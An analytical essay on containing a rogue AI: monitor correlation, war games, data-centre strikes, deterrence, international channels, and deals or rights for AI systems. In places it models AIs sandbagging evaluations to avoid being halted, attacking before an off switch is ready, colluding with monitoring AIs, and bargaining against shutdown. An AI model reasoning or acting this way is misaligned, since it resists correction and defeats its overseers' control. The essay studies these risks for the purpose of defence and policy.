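If each monitor fails 20% of the time, three independent monitors all fail together 0.8% of the time. If the monitors always give the same result in 25% of cases and are independent in the rest, all three fail 5.6% of the time, and adding seven more like them reduces this only to 5%. Replacing one of the three with a different kind of monitor, such as an older model, a simple program that counts outgoing data, or a person, would help more.

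Models from rival companies may be less different than they look, since developers often train on similar text and sometimes on one another's outputs. A rogue AI can also send messages to the defenders' AI, for example by writing invitations to defect in the logs being analysed. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Defenders could send their own AI forged invitations and check whether it reports them, although it might recognise the test.

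### Which AI to use against which rogue

| Use of AI | Resource it affects | Possible effect | Speed | Main cost or danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and analysing logs | Information, time | Cuts days of investigation to hours | Minutes to hours | False alarms; a monitor that sides with the rogue |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Networks, information | Leaves the rogue fewer ways into machines | Hours to find, often weeks to patch | Overworked maintainers, outages |
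| Digital vermin | Compute | Unknown; depends on how well they compete | Probably hours, once built | Owners lose the use of their machines |
| Hunter/killer AI | Compute | Could delete copies faster than the rogue makes them | Probably hours, once built | Damage to machines; a second rogue AI |

Against a confined AI, the most useful role for other AI systems is monitoring, provided that the monitor is not another copy of the model it watches. An AI built to hunt the rogue one would add a serious risk for little benefit, because people can cut the confined AI's power.

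Of the three cases, only a rogue AI that has copied itself onto many computers might justify using another AI to hunt it, since people could not find and delete thousands of copies by hand. The hunting AI would need to be tested long before it was needed, in a sealed network and against a model at least as capable as itself. Governments that switched off every AI in an emergency would also switch off the ones defending against the rogue AI, so they would need to decide beforehand which systems to keep running.

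If a rogue AI is entrenched in services such as hospitals, another AI may be most useful as a backup that lets officials switch the rogue one off sooner. But even a different company's model might have the same fault, so a hospital would still need staff who can run the wards without either AI.

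## Could armed forces and governments act together in time?

Software can search for a rogue AI, but only people can order a missile strike or ask a foreign government to cut the power to a building. The United States alone has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and a rogue AI may start with none, but almost all of that force would be useless at first. Before a government can use its army, it has to know that an AI is responsible for the attack, find the machines the AI runs on, establish who has the authority to give the order, and deal with the country where those machines are.

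Suppose a government has an 80% chance of settling each of these four matters within a day. If the chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of being ready to act by then.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025, RAND simulated such a crisis with American officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation from the players. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

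The crisis had two stages:

1. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

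In the first stage, the players got stuck on attribution, meaning the question of who had attacked. The best response depended on the answer.

| Suspect | Response the players discussed | What it required of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt a move in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing; China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership, if possible |
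| A rogue AI | Lock down networks to stop the AI from spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. The players were also uncomfortable waiting for proof because they feared further attacks, and they said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale without help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign.

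The second stage was not much easier, even though players now knew the culprit. In every run, they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulses, which could harm people more than the AI. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to organise a response. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed.

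Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because RAND had written the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario. The difficulty with attribution is more convincing, because it arose in all four runs with different players and follows from the options themselves.

### Telling a rogue AI from a foreign attack

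Evidence from a rival country could settle the question sooner. In general,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if an AI did it / chance if the rival did it)

Suppose American analysts at first think China is four times as likely as a rogue AI to be responsible for an attack. They then learn that Chinese power stations have failed too, which is eight times as likely if an AI is responsible as if China is. The odds are now 2 to 1 that the attacker is an AI.

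But Chinese officials would hold most of that evidence, and if China were guilty, they would have good reason to invent it. Satellite photographs of dark cities would be more persuasive than a phone call from those officials. A rogue AI could also plant clues that incriminate one of its opponents, so that two states suspect each other and have less force left to use against the AI.

The AI's developer may know more than any intelligence agency. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require each developer to write a "national security case", a set of claims about a system's safety, before deploying it. The developer would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakened one of those claims, and the agency could coordinate containment. This test is much broader than one based on deaths or damage, because an unauthorised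 break-in that hurt nobody would still count if the developer had claimed its system would not do such a thing. But a developer might not have written a case for an unreleased research model, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### National plans

The British government commissioned another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, ministers would have to argue about whether there was an emergency while the AI was growing.

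Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments track computing resources and protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and that developers rehearse how they would escalate a warning.

Britain had no law specific to AI in January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis and relied heavily on voluntary promises from AI companies. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao explains that the think tank wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. It also wants the companies to take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

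A British minister said in February 2026 that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the National Risk Register classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for medium- to long-term challenges that suits a slow decline in oversight better than an attack that unfolds in a week. Even with new powers, a British minister could block access to an American model in Britain but could not switch it off in Virginia.

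China has more control over what its companies release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes rules from 2023 under which companies must pass a security assessment and then register any public AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. These rules give officials a list of models and the companies to call. They apply to services for the public, so they may not cover an agent that goes rogue inside a developer's laboratory.

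### What readiness would involve

Britain entered the Second World War with a War Book, which set out what each department had to do when war came. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that nobody could have designed or carried out the 1939 edition without existing emergency powers and earlier War Books going back to 1911. An AI equivalent would name the officials who may order a data centre to be isolated, their deputies, and the evidence they need before doing so. A government that waited for a crisis to draft the law granting these powers might not finish before the crisis was over.

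Officials also need a list of sites. When the RAND players wanted to know what to unplug, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's official sectors, which are broad categories such as "energy". A useful list would give the address of each important building, the engineer on duty, the switch that disconnects the building and the services that would stop. It should exist on paper, because an AI could alter a digital copy or use it to choose targets.

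The people on that list must be reachable without the internet. Radios, couriers and one-time pads would be enough for short orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system that could help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three of the institute's writers, also urges the American and Chinese governments to get into the habit of talking before they have to.

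An army is also vulnerable if its own systems rely on the suspect AI. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports by several news organisations that the US military used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during its strikes on Iran. If a model in that role went rogue, commanders would lose its help just when they needed it. If they did not notice, they might trust a false list of targets.

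The US military is becoming more automated. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills introduced in June would protect human judgement and skills in the armed forces, but neither has passed. Armed forces can maintain old skills cheaply. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

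Regular drills would show whether any of this works. If practice raised the chance of settling each of the four matters within a day from 80% to 95%, the chance of being ready to act would rise from 41% to 81%. A drill might have revealed that Services Australia checked its inbox for tip-offs only once a day.

Some military thinkers doubt that such preparations could be enough. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues that conventional military and strategic frameworks cannot contain an AI that far exceeds human ability, and that cutting off its power is more a hope than a strategy. That may be true of an AI that already controls weapons. In Zweibelson's scenario, however, the American AI first asks for unrestricted access to all defence systems, then gains total control of them and fights a devastating war with its Chinese counterpart. A government that had decided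 in advance to refuse such a request would at least force the AI to find another way to gain control.

### Striking a data centre

Bombing a data centre was mostly hypothetical until 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another strike damaged infrastructure near a third in Bahrain. Amazon warned that the physical damage would make recovery slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn reports that the outages affected banks, payments and delivery apps across the region. An Iranian news agency said the attackers targeted the Bahrain site because of its suspected role in supporting the US military.

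These buildings are easy to hit because they are large and their cooling units and generators often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a whole site offline. Against a rogue AI, disabling the cooling would be better than flattening the building, because it would endanger fewer people and leave the disks intact for investigators. But the chips might survive too, and the AI could run on them again if its helpers repaired the cooling.

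The attack also shows that a strike can leave some computing power intact. Amazon divides its UAE region into three "availability zones", groups of data centres designed to fail independently. The drones knocked out two of the zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. An AI with equal computing power in each zone would have kept a third of it. If it then doubled its chips every week, it would have regained its original computing power in about 11 days.

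A strike makes little sense when the owner or local authorities are willing to cut the power. It might be justified if they refused, or if the AI had taken control of the site and its defences. Without the host country's consent, the strike would be an attack on that country as well as the AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments might also threaten one another's data centres to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Its writers are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

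One argument for deterrence starts with a state watching a rival race towards superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Either way, the state has a reason to sabotage the project, and a rival that expects sabotage has a reason not to start.

The threatened actions grow more severe in steps:

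1. Spying on the developer's staff and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights or quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because nobody can reliably protect a large AI project. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, spies and hackers could still get in. The March strikes support their view that sites above ground are vulnerable.

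It is less clear that vulnerability would deter anyone. Let G be what a government expects to gain from a successful project, C what it would lose if rivals disabled the project, and d the chance that they would do so. The government has reason to hold back only if

d > G / (G + C)

If success were worth $10 trillion and sabotage would cost $500 billion, d would have to exceed 95%. Rivals could lower that threshold to 50% by threatening other losses that raised C to $10 trillion. Deterrence may therefore depend on the most dangerous threats on the list, although the proposal is meant to avoid their use.

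Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks that leave few traces, because they cause little diplomatic trouble. But a government whose training runs keep failing may not realize it is being sabotaged, and may blame its engineers and carry on. They partly address this by asking states to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge. Stealing a model's weights could make matters worse, because it creates another copy of the AI that could escape.

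The most serious objection to MAIM comes from considering it alongside the Robot Insurgency exercise. If states expected one another to sabotage data centres, damage by a rogue AI to a Chinese data centre would look exactly like US sabotage. MAIM would therefore make attribution harder when a mistake would be most dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a stable standoff would require states to agree on what each level of attack means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. They also suggest joint off switches, and restrictions on chips to keep decisions in the hands of rational governments. These conditions would improve the proposal, but rivals would need a good deal of trust to meet them.

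Even then, MAIM influences governments, not AI. It might make a state slower to take a risk, which would be valuable, but it could not deter a loss of control that nobody foresaw. Once an AI had spread, there would be no single project left to threaten.

### The US-China incident channel

The first formal talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, alarm over Anthropic's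 Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent said afterwards the next step was to define shared protocols for threats including uncontrollable agents. Days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as being set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

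When the US and China announced an AI incident channel, neither government explained what counted as an incident or which agency would answer, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two views on what the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a report whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

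Triolo's threshold is better suited to a rogue AI because it could trigger a warning while the AI was still weak. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach but not the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, since Australia isn't one of the two countries.

A hotline also depends on what companies tell their governments. Triolo says both countries would first have to require reports from their largest AI companies. A direct line to Beijing would not have shortened Australia's wait for OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

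The other government might not answer the call, either. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* doubt that the two countries would use an alert system effectively, given their mistrust and competition. Regular calls about minor incidents would give each side some practice in judging whether the other was telling the truth.

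On 20 November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

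If both armies kept to it, a rogue AI would have to deceive or overpower a person before it could use their weapons. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people. Human approval adds very little protection if an officer approves every target within seconds.

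### Treaties and the states that stay out

An agreement between the United States and China would still leave out about 18% of the world's computing power. If an AI's copies were spread evenly across the world's chips and doubled in number every week, the AI would need about two weeks to recover if only the United States removed the copies on its chips, and 17 days if China did so too. If countries with 99% of the computing power took part, recovery would take more than six weeks.

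Countries could agree in advance, through a treaty, to disconnect a named site within hours of a justified request, which would remove most of the need for air strikes. The Center for AI Safety has proposed a "symmetric international off switch", according to the House of Lords Library. If such a switch stopped every country's most powerful AI systems at the same time, no government would have to fear falling behind by using it. The treaty would have to exempt the AI systems defending against the rogue AI.

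Hendrycks and colleagues object that states will break any treaty on AI development that nobody can verify. Inspections and chip registers could partly answer that objection. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) considers coordination close to impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It recommends preparing for the aftermath of a crisis, when governments may be more willing to act, and having draft commitments ready.

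As a precedent, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. That would be far too long if the first AI crisis were still going on, so ready-made drafts are most useful if that crisis is small.

A single state can also undo much of what the others achieve. Its leaders might think the rogue AI is working for them, accept its offers of money or weapons, or dismiss the warnings as a rival's trick. In the following example, the United States has 40 units of usable resources, China has 20, the rest of the world has 40, and the AI has 2.

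| Case | People's resources | AI's resources | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states work together | 100 | 2 | 50 to 1 |
| The US and China each hold back half to guard against the other | 70 | 2 | 35 to 1 |
| A small state shelters the AI and gives it the use of 5 units | 95 | 7 | 14 to 1 |
| Both happen | 65 | 7 | 9 to 1 |

The small state reduces humanity's advantage more than the two great powers' suspicion does, because adding its 5 units more than triples what the AI has. Winning such a state over may take fewer resources than defeating it. Other countries could offer it replacement computing power, or protection from whatever the AI has threatened.

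### How much states could add

| Measure | Resource it affects | Possible effect | Speed | Where it would help most | Main cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers, site lists and drills | Time, armed force | Doubles the chance of acting within a day in the example | Months or years to prepare, hours to use | All three situations | Staff time, strong powers in few hands |
| Strike on a data centre | Compute | Removes one site's computing power | Minutes to hours after the decision | An AI confined to a site whose host refuses to act | Deaths, lost services, possible retaliation |
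| MAIM | Compute | May delay a dangerous project | Before the AI is finished | An AI still in training | More suspicion between states |
| Incident channel | Information, time | Raises the lead from 35 to 50 to 1 in the example, if it ends mutual suspicion | Minutes, if someone answers | A spread AI | Some loss of secrecy |
| Shutdown treaty | Compute, networks | Leaves 1% of computing power out of reach instead of 18% | Years to negotiate, hours to use | A spread AI | Inspections, less national control |

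Armed force adds little against a confined AI in a cooperative country, where an engineer can switch it off. If the AI has spread, soldiers can guard power stations and seize machines that others have found, though the police may often be better placed to do this.

Weapons are poorly suited to fighting an AI entrenched in hospitals and banks. One entrenched in the army would be even harder to fight, because the officers who had to act against it would be getting their maps, messages and advice from it. They would need to have practised giving orders without it.

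## Could these measures provoke a conflict or be abused?

Most of these measures are meant for a conflict that has already begun. But an AI that knows about them may change its plans beforehand, and the people who control them may use them for other purposes.

### Why enemies usually prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so enemies would normally do better to agree on how to divide resources than to fight. Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why enemies sometimes fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power.

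Two sides compete for a stock of resources. War destroys a share d of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, then on average

value of fighting to the AI = p(1 − d)

value of fighting to people = (1 − p)(1 − d)

These add up to 1 − d, so keeping the peace leaves an extra share d for the two sides to divide. Both prefer a deal to war if the AI's share is between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The deal can be informal, with people letting an AI keep running while it keeps doing useful work.

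In the following example there are 100 units of resources, and war would destroy 20 of them.

| Situation | AI's chance of winning | Fighting is worth, to the AI | Fighting is worth, to people | AI's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 8 | 72 | 8 to 28 |
| After people strengthen their defences | 1% | 0.8 | 79.2 | 0.8 to 20.8 |
| After the AI becomes more powerful | 60% | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |

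There is always a deal that both sides should prefer, but two problems can prevent it.

Hidden information can prevent a deal. If the AI thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it will want at least 32 units. If people think its chance is 10%, they will offer at most 28. In general, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds people's estimate by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here.

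Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, there have been no wars between people and AI to learn from, and many people may assume that an AI could never win. Both sides also have reason to bluff. An AI could prove its strength by revealing how it would attack, but people would then fix the weaknesses it had found.

The other problem is that the balance of power shifts as the AI grows stronger. People can expect 72 units if they fight today, but at most 52 from a deal after the AI becomes more powerful. The AI could promise to accept a small share permanently, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack now, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Goldstein compares humanity's position to Israel's in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from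 developing nuclear weapons.

### When defences deter an AI

Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences can deter an AI because they make a takeover harder to plan and its outcome less certain. In the bargaining model, an AI attacks if fighting is worth more to it than peace. Suppose peace is worth 5 units to the AI. With a 10% chance of winning, fighting is worth 8, so it attacks. If better defences reduce its chance of winning to 5%, fighting is worth 4, so it stays at peace.

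The lower chance of winning deters the AI here, and uncertainty about that chance would not deter it on its own. An AI that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18% should act as if it knew the chance was 10%. An AI that cares much more about its first few units than about later ones would be easier to deter, because it would rather keep 5 units than gamble them on a small chance of 80.

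Deterrence also requires the AI to have something to lose. If it expects people to delete it whatever it does, it gains nothing from peace, so even a 1% chance of winning a conflict is better. Salib and Goldstein (2026) conclude in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threatening such an AI with further penalties would add little, since it already expects the worst.

The AI must also believe that people would carry out their threats. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI that can steal resources but can't escape punishment. The threat is credible only if carrying it out would cost people less than the harm they want to prevent. If a theft would do $100 billion of damage and people could stop it only with a power cut that would cost $300 billion, the AI might reasonably expect them to do nothing. If stored food and backup power reduced the cost of the cut to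 $60 billion, the threat would become credible. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that preparing for shutdowns helps to deter an AI.

### When defences provoke an early attack

Suppose the AI has 10 units in peacetime and a 10% chance of winning a war. Fighting has an expected value of only 8 units, so it stays peaceful. Its developer then announces a new off switch that will be ready in six months and will cut the AI's chance of winning to 1%. After that, people could reduce its share to 1 unit and fighting would still be worth less to it than peace. If the AI expects them to do so, it should attack before the switch is ready.

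Goldstein makes a similar point about off switches. Agreeing to install one also means agreeing to weaken the AI, so a compromise is unusually hard to find.

Provoking the AI to attack early can help people. If it would otherwise have waited to attack until it had a 60% chance of winning, provoking it while its chance is 10% greatly improves people's odds. Provocation does the most harm when the AI would otherwise have stayed peaceful.

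Defences are more likely to deter an AI if people install them before it can do much damage and also let it keep something it values. They are more likely to provoke it if it already has a real chance of winning, expects that chance to fall sharply and has time to act. Long public debates give it that time. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, has been public since July 2026 and is not yet law.

Developers can shorten the dangerous period by securing an AI's weights and off switch before they train it, or at least before they give it access to tools. They could tell the AI that the defences exist without revealing how they work.

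A badly chosen rule for stopping AI could also teach it to hide. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a rule that halts any AI above a certain level of ability. An AI that wants to continue has reason to score badly on purpose if

cost of hiding < (1 − chance of being caught) × value of continuing

If an AI values continuing to operate at 20 units and tests catch 70% of attempts to hide ability, hiding is worthwhile for the AI whenever the downsides total less than 6 units (30% of 20). This applies to well-meaning AIs too, if they want to continue their work, so a deliberately low score doesn't prove that an AI has gone rogue. Mohseni recommends that decisions to halt an AI not depend on its ability alone.

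If fighting started, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes hold back because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack. An AI might have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists", which could match each city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the AI attacked that city. But people would have to know which clusters the AI valued, and the AI might have copies of itself elsewhere.

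### Trade and legal rights

If an AI is hard to deter because it has nothing to lose, one solution is to give it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein start with a simple game, in which "attack" includes switching off or retraining the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

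Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might, for example, supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. But a long series of small trades would make both sides richer and give each a reason not to destroy the other.

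In their game, peace would be better for each side than launching a one-sided attack only if future trade were worth more than 2,000 to each. At 100 a year, trade would take over 20 years to exceed that value. Even then, each side should attack if it expected the other to, so peace would still require some trust.

A right not to be switched off would be less reliable by itself. It benefits the AI but disadvantages people, so they would be tempted to withdraw it. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since such rights could quickly change the balance of power.

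Property rights would still increase the AI's resources, which most measures against a rogue AI are meant to limit. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI's strength matters less than whether it gains more from trade than from war. That is a good argument for an AI that depends on people, but relying on it is risky if nobody knows how close the AI is to no longer needing them. Registered accounts would at least let people see what the AI owned, and a court could freeze those accounts.

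### Paying an AI to confess

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a narrower deal with AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misconduct, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

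Such an AI might accept because it expects a newer model to replace it, and that model may not share its goals. It should take the deal if

offer × chance that people will pay > p(1 − d)

If the AI has a 1% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.8 units to it. An offer of 2 units is enough if it thinks people are 50% likely to deliver, but not if it thinks they are 30% likely. An AI with an 80% chance of winning and the same 50% trust would want more than 128 units, and only 100 exist. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Being honest with AIs* also notes that a company probably couldn't compensate an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

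Even 2% of the world's resources is far more than any company could promise. Some AIs might want much less, such as good treatment for themselves or money for animal welfare. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that governments might have to take part because companies lack the authority to offer what an AI wants. It also suggests that the opportunity to make a deal could be short, because if AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between an AI that people can control without a deal and one that is too powerful to be satisfied by a deal.

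### Why either side might not believe the other

An AI has good reasons to doubt an offer. People routinely lie to AI systems in tests, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out, and developers control much of what those systems see. The false passwords and forged invitations that help catch a rogue AI would give it more reason for doubt, because a real offer would look like another trap.

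Forethought therefore supports an honesty policy, in which a company states when it intends to tell its AI the truth. The company could keep using traps elsewhere, but it would have to follow the policy even when lying would be useful. Paying for small favours promptly would also give the company a record of keeping its word.

People have just as much reason to doubt an AI's promises. Deals with it are safer when people can immediately check what it provides, such as information about a security flaw. If it promises to stop planning an attack, they may not know for years whether it has.

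A much stronger AI might break even a promise it had made sincerely. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people can accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

dependence on people + cost people can impose > share people need

Each term is a fraction of resources or output. Suppose people need 20% of resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 10%, such a deal is possible. If robots later reduce the loss from going without human help to 3%, and the share people could destroy falls to 5%, the deal is no longer possible.

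Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade, but they think even very capable AIs could gain from human work for a long time. Mohseni is more pessimistic and recommends making binding arrangements while people can still halt the AI's development. On either view, deals are better suited to weak AIs than to strong ones, and people would still need a way to shut an AI down.

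### When people misuse the powers

A government able to shut down any AI system or data centre could use that power against its critics. During an election, it could switch off an AI service that opposition parties use and say that the evidence of danger is secret. Records of who rents chips could reveal which newspaper is analysing leaked documents. Companies could abuse their shutdown powers too, for example by cutting off a competitor that relies on their model and calling it a safety measure.

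US politicians proposed an internet kill switch in 2010 but dropped the idea, partly because of concerns about free speech, according to Reason. Iran's internet shutdown during the January protests shows that governments can use this power to suppress speech.

Controlling a resource an AI needs also gives the controlling group power over everyone else, so a chip authority could protect humanity from a rogue AI and still leave most people at the authority's mercy. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group with such control stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs people. Everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

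### False alarms

Real emergencies should be rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. If a national emergency happens once in 50 years, and a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any day, it would raise about 18 false alarms for every real emergency. If two independent detectors had to agree, they would raise a false alarm about once in 2,700 years. But the detectors might share a fault, or an AI might trigger both.

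A person can sometimes notice that an alarm makes no sense. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, but the decision depended on his judgement alone.

A mistaken shutdown could also start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Other AI systems might conclude that cooperation offers no protection, and a foreign government might take the disruption for an attack. Repeated mistakes would make the public less willing to accept a shutdown in a real emergency.

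### Switches that an attacker could seize

In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

A national AI switch would be an even more attractive target, because a rogue AI could use the switch to shut down the AI systems defending against it. If a switch disconnects automatically when someone tampers with it, an attacker who can't take control of it may still be able to cause a shutdown by damaging the switch.

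Separate manual switches at each site are much harder to seize all at once. But operating them means calling or visiting every site, which could take hours.

### Dividing authority without losing too much time

Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes abuse harder but could also delay a necessary one. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a shutdown, perhaps because of bribery or deception, and a 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

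| Approval needed from | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of no shutdown when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three of five officials to agree is far better on both counts than relying on one. The five should work for different institutions, since a president who could dismiss all of them would effectively control every key.

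Time limits are harder to design. If an order expires after 72 hours unless a judge or parliament renews it, a government can't easily turn an emergency into permanent rule, but a rogue AI that knows the deadline can hide until it passes. One compromise is for the government's authority to expire on a fixed date while an independent body decides which services to restore and in what order.

| Safeguard | Main danger it reduces | Cost in speed |
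|---|---|---|
| Approval from three of five officials | Abuse, stolen keys | Minutes to hours |
| A second, independent detector | False alarms | The time it takes to check |
| Orders that expire unless renewed | Permanent emergency rule | None at first; reviews take up time later |
| Court approval to search rental or payment records | Surveillance of critics | Hours, unless a judge is on call |
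| Public review and compensation afterwards | Careless or political shutdowns | None directly, though fear of blame may make officials hesitate |

A two-hour delay to collect approvals would matter little against an AI that doubles its resources every week, but an AI that doubled as fast as the one in Palisade's simulation would grow almost fivefold in that time.

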